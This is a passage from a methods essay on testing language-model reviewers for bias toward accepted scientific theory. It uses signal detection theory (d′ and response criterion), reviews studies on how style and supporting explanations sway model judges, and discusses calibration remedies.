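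2. Write four versions of each manuscript, with sound or flawed methods and a result that fits accepted theory or contradicts it. Planting the flaw, for example by letting patients choose their own treatment, supplies an answer key for soundness.
3. Match the versions for length, clarity, number of references and confidence of tone. Include negative claims on both sides, because challenges to accepted theory often take that form.
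4. Have one group of specialists check the methods with the results hidden, and another group rate how well each result fits accepted theory. Drop the manuscripts on which the specialists disagree.
5. Give people and models the same manuscripts and ask separately whether the methods are sound, how probable the hypothesis is and whether it deserves a further test. Each person should see only one version of a manuscript, but a model can judge all four.
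6. Ask the human raters what they believe about each dispute, and what they think most specialists believe.

The matching is necessary because model reviewers respond to style. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that rewriting papers in more confident language, without changing their scientific content, often changed a model's decision from reject to accept. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers, which raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points.

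Researchers should also compare human and model scores within each of the four conditions, because overall agreement between them can hide a bias. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to proposals that people had written with AI help than to proposals by human teams, while human panels showed little or no such preference.

### Why the content-effect score is not enough

The content-effect score (CE) can be calculated from the answers about soundness, with "fits accepted theory" in place of "plausible". But CE doesn't show whether a judge has become stricter about unconventional work or worse at assessing it. Here are two invented judges:

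| | Accepts, fits theory: sound / unsound (%) | Accepts, contradicts theory: sound / unsound (%) | CE | d′, fits theory | d′, contradicts theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 / 40 | 60 / 10 | 0.30 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Judge B | 90 / 10 | 60 / 40 | 0 | 2.56 | 0.51 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge tells good cases from bad ones (d′) from how readily it says yes (the response criterion, c). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which in this case are:

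d′ = z(share of sound cases accepted) − z(share of unsound cases accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of sound cases accepted) + z(share of unsound cases accepted)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50 percent, 0.25 for 60 percent and 1.28 for 90 percent, and it is −0.25 for 40 percent and −1.28 for 10 percent. For Judge A, d′ is 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 when the result fits accepted theory and 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 when it contradicts it. Judge A is equally good at detecting flaws in both cases, and only its criterion changes, from −0.51 to +0.51.

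Judge B has the more serious problem, although its CE is 0. When a result contradicts accepted theory, it can barely distinguish sound methods from unsound ones. It rejects more sound methods and accepts more unsound ones, and these errors cancel in the CE formula. A funder could correct Judge A by lowering the acceptance threshold for unconventional work, but no change in the threshold would help Judge B.

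Whether Judge A is biased depends on the information it has about the cases. Its shift in criterion would be the best policy if the odds of sound methods were about 4.8 times higher among studies that fit accepted theory than among studies that don't. The proposed test makes these odds equal for both groups. If the judge is told this and its criterion still shifts, prior probability can't justify the shift.

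The criterion also depends on the prompt, so every judge needs the same instructions, with the order of the answer options randomised. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether signal detection theory suits language models by changing prompts in ways that should affect only how readily the models say yes. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where it could shift, while d′ changed reliably in three of them. Reordering the answer options shifted the criterion by an average of 0.78, not much less than Judge A's shift of 1.03.

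Cai, Wang and colleagues used this analysis in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (October 2026). Fourteen models judged answers to questions about images, such as medical scans and charts, with or without an explanation supporting the answer. On average, a plain explanation lowered the rejection rate from 42.4 to 29.7 percent for wrong answers and from 23.3 to 12.6 percent for right ones. The criterion shifted by 0.39 towards acceptance, with no clear change in average d′. Accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could have missed this shift.

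Empty explanations did not make the judges more lenient, which suggests that the judges were responding to the content of the explanations. Familiar scientific theories may also make judges more lenient, since they make it easy to write a convincing explanation.

The test would have to be large. With 100 cases in each cell and acceptance rates like Judge A's, the difference between two d′ values has a margin of error of about 0.6, which is small enough to detect Judge B's problem but not a mild one. Confidence ratings would also help, because the formulas assume that the evidence for sound and unsound cases varies equally, which can't be checked from yes-or-no answers.

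### Remedies for judges of hypotheses

Evidence that longer reasoning reduces these biases is mixed. It reduced belief bias in most tests on syllogisms but made GPT-4o worse at marking with an absurd answer key. Cai and colleagues found that explanations still raised judges' ratings of wrong answers when the judges had to reason before giving a verdict. Igoe and colleagues asked models for the probability of biological hypotheses with known outcomes. Reasoning improved an untrained model's probabilities but gave no advantage after training. No one has tested whether reasoning makes models less likely to favour accepted theory over equally well-supported alternatives.

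Instructions to be cautious are a poor choice here. In Cai and colleagues' study, telling judges to decide conservatively increased how often they rejected wrong answers by about a quarter on average, but the effect ranged from a gain of 23 percentage points in one model to a slight loss in another. Asking judges to answer the question themselves first helped about half as much. Neither instruction has been tried on unconventional hypotheses. With these, extra caution might make judges reject more good ideas, and a judge that answers first will start from its own beliefs.

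Scoring prior probability and strength of evidence separately would directly address double counting. One model could assess the methods without seeing the result, another could estimate the hypothesis's probability before seeing any evidence, and a program could combine the two scores. Bao and colleagues found some evidence that separate scores carry different information. In biology, a model trained only on novelty ratings picked the more feasible hypothesis just 45 percent of the time, so a single "quality" score would hide a conflict between novelty and feasibility.

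Calculating a decision from the scores can also work better than asking a model for the decision. Igoe and colleagues had models choose which of 16 experiments to look at first. A program that calculated each experiment's expected information from their trained model's probabilities gained about 2.5 times as much information as the best model that chose directly. The trained model did no better than the others when it chose directly. The hypotheses were real, but the researchers did not test whether separate scores reduce a preference for accepted ideas.

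Hiding a study's conclusion is suitable when evaluators are judging its methods. Some journals already do this through registered reports, in which they review a study's plan before anyone knows the results. Liu and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for conferences, with some places reserved for exploratory work, but they haven't tested it even in their simulation. Hiding conclusions is also untested for models that judge hypotheses. It can't help with an idea that nobody has tried yet, because there is no result to hide and the evaluator has to see the hypothesis to judge it.

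Hiding the supporting argument from judges can make them stricter without making them better at judging. In Cai and colleagues' study, judges rejected more wrong answers without the explanations, but also more right ones. Hiding the argument may also remove the only reason to consider an unconventional hypothesis.

Varied judges are useful where their errors differ, and the measurements above suggest choosing judges whose errors are weakly correlated instead of choosing models from different companies. A panel could include people with different theories, or models trained on ratings from rival schools of thought. The studies of error correlation did not use scientific hypotheses, so the benefit for judging unconventional ideas is unknown.

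Calibrating models on experiments with known outcomes is the method for reducing bias best supported by tests on real hypotheses. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on thousands of biological results, which lowered its Brier score to 0.177 (always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, and lower is better). The trained model ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for Claude Opus 5. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a trained system picked the better of two AI research ideas 77 percent of the time, with published results determining which idea was better.

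This training does not transfer fully to new fields. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it kept the right scale of probabilities but lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. Knowing when a prediction is reliable is a separate skill. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) found this skill in human experts but not in the models of 2025. Experts and models both correctly predicted about a fifth of the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80 percent on those they considered predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent regardless of how predictable they considered the experiments.

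A judge can be well calibrated overall and still be biased against unconventional ideas. Suppose a judge gives conventional hypotheses an average probability of 60 percent and unconventional ones 20 percent, but 50 percent of the conventional hypotheses and 30 percent of the unconventional ones turn out to be true. With equal numbers of each, the average prediction and the overall share that are true are both 40 percent, even though the judge overestimates conventional hypotheses by 10 percentage points and underestimates unconventional ones by 10. Developers therefore need to check calibration separately for each group.

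They also need outcomes for ideas that evaluators would normally reject. A collection of past experiments contains mostly ideas that somebody thought worth testing, so it provides little evidence about the rest. A funder could test a random sample of the proposals that its reviewers and models turned down. If the evaluators had given 100 sampled unconventional proposals an average 5 percent chance of success and 15 succeeded, the funder would have good evidence that its evaluators were undervaluing such ideas.
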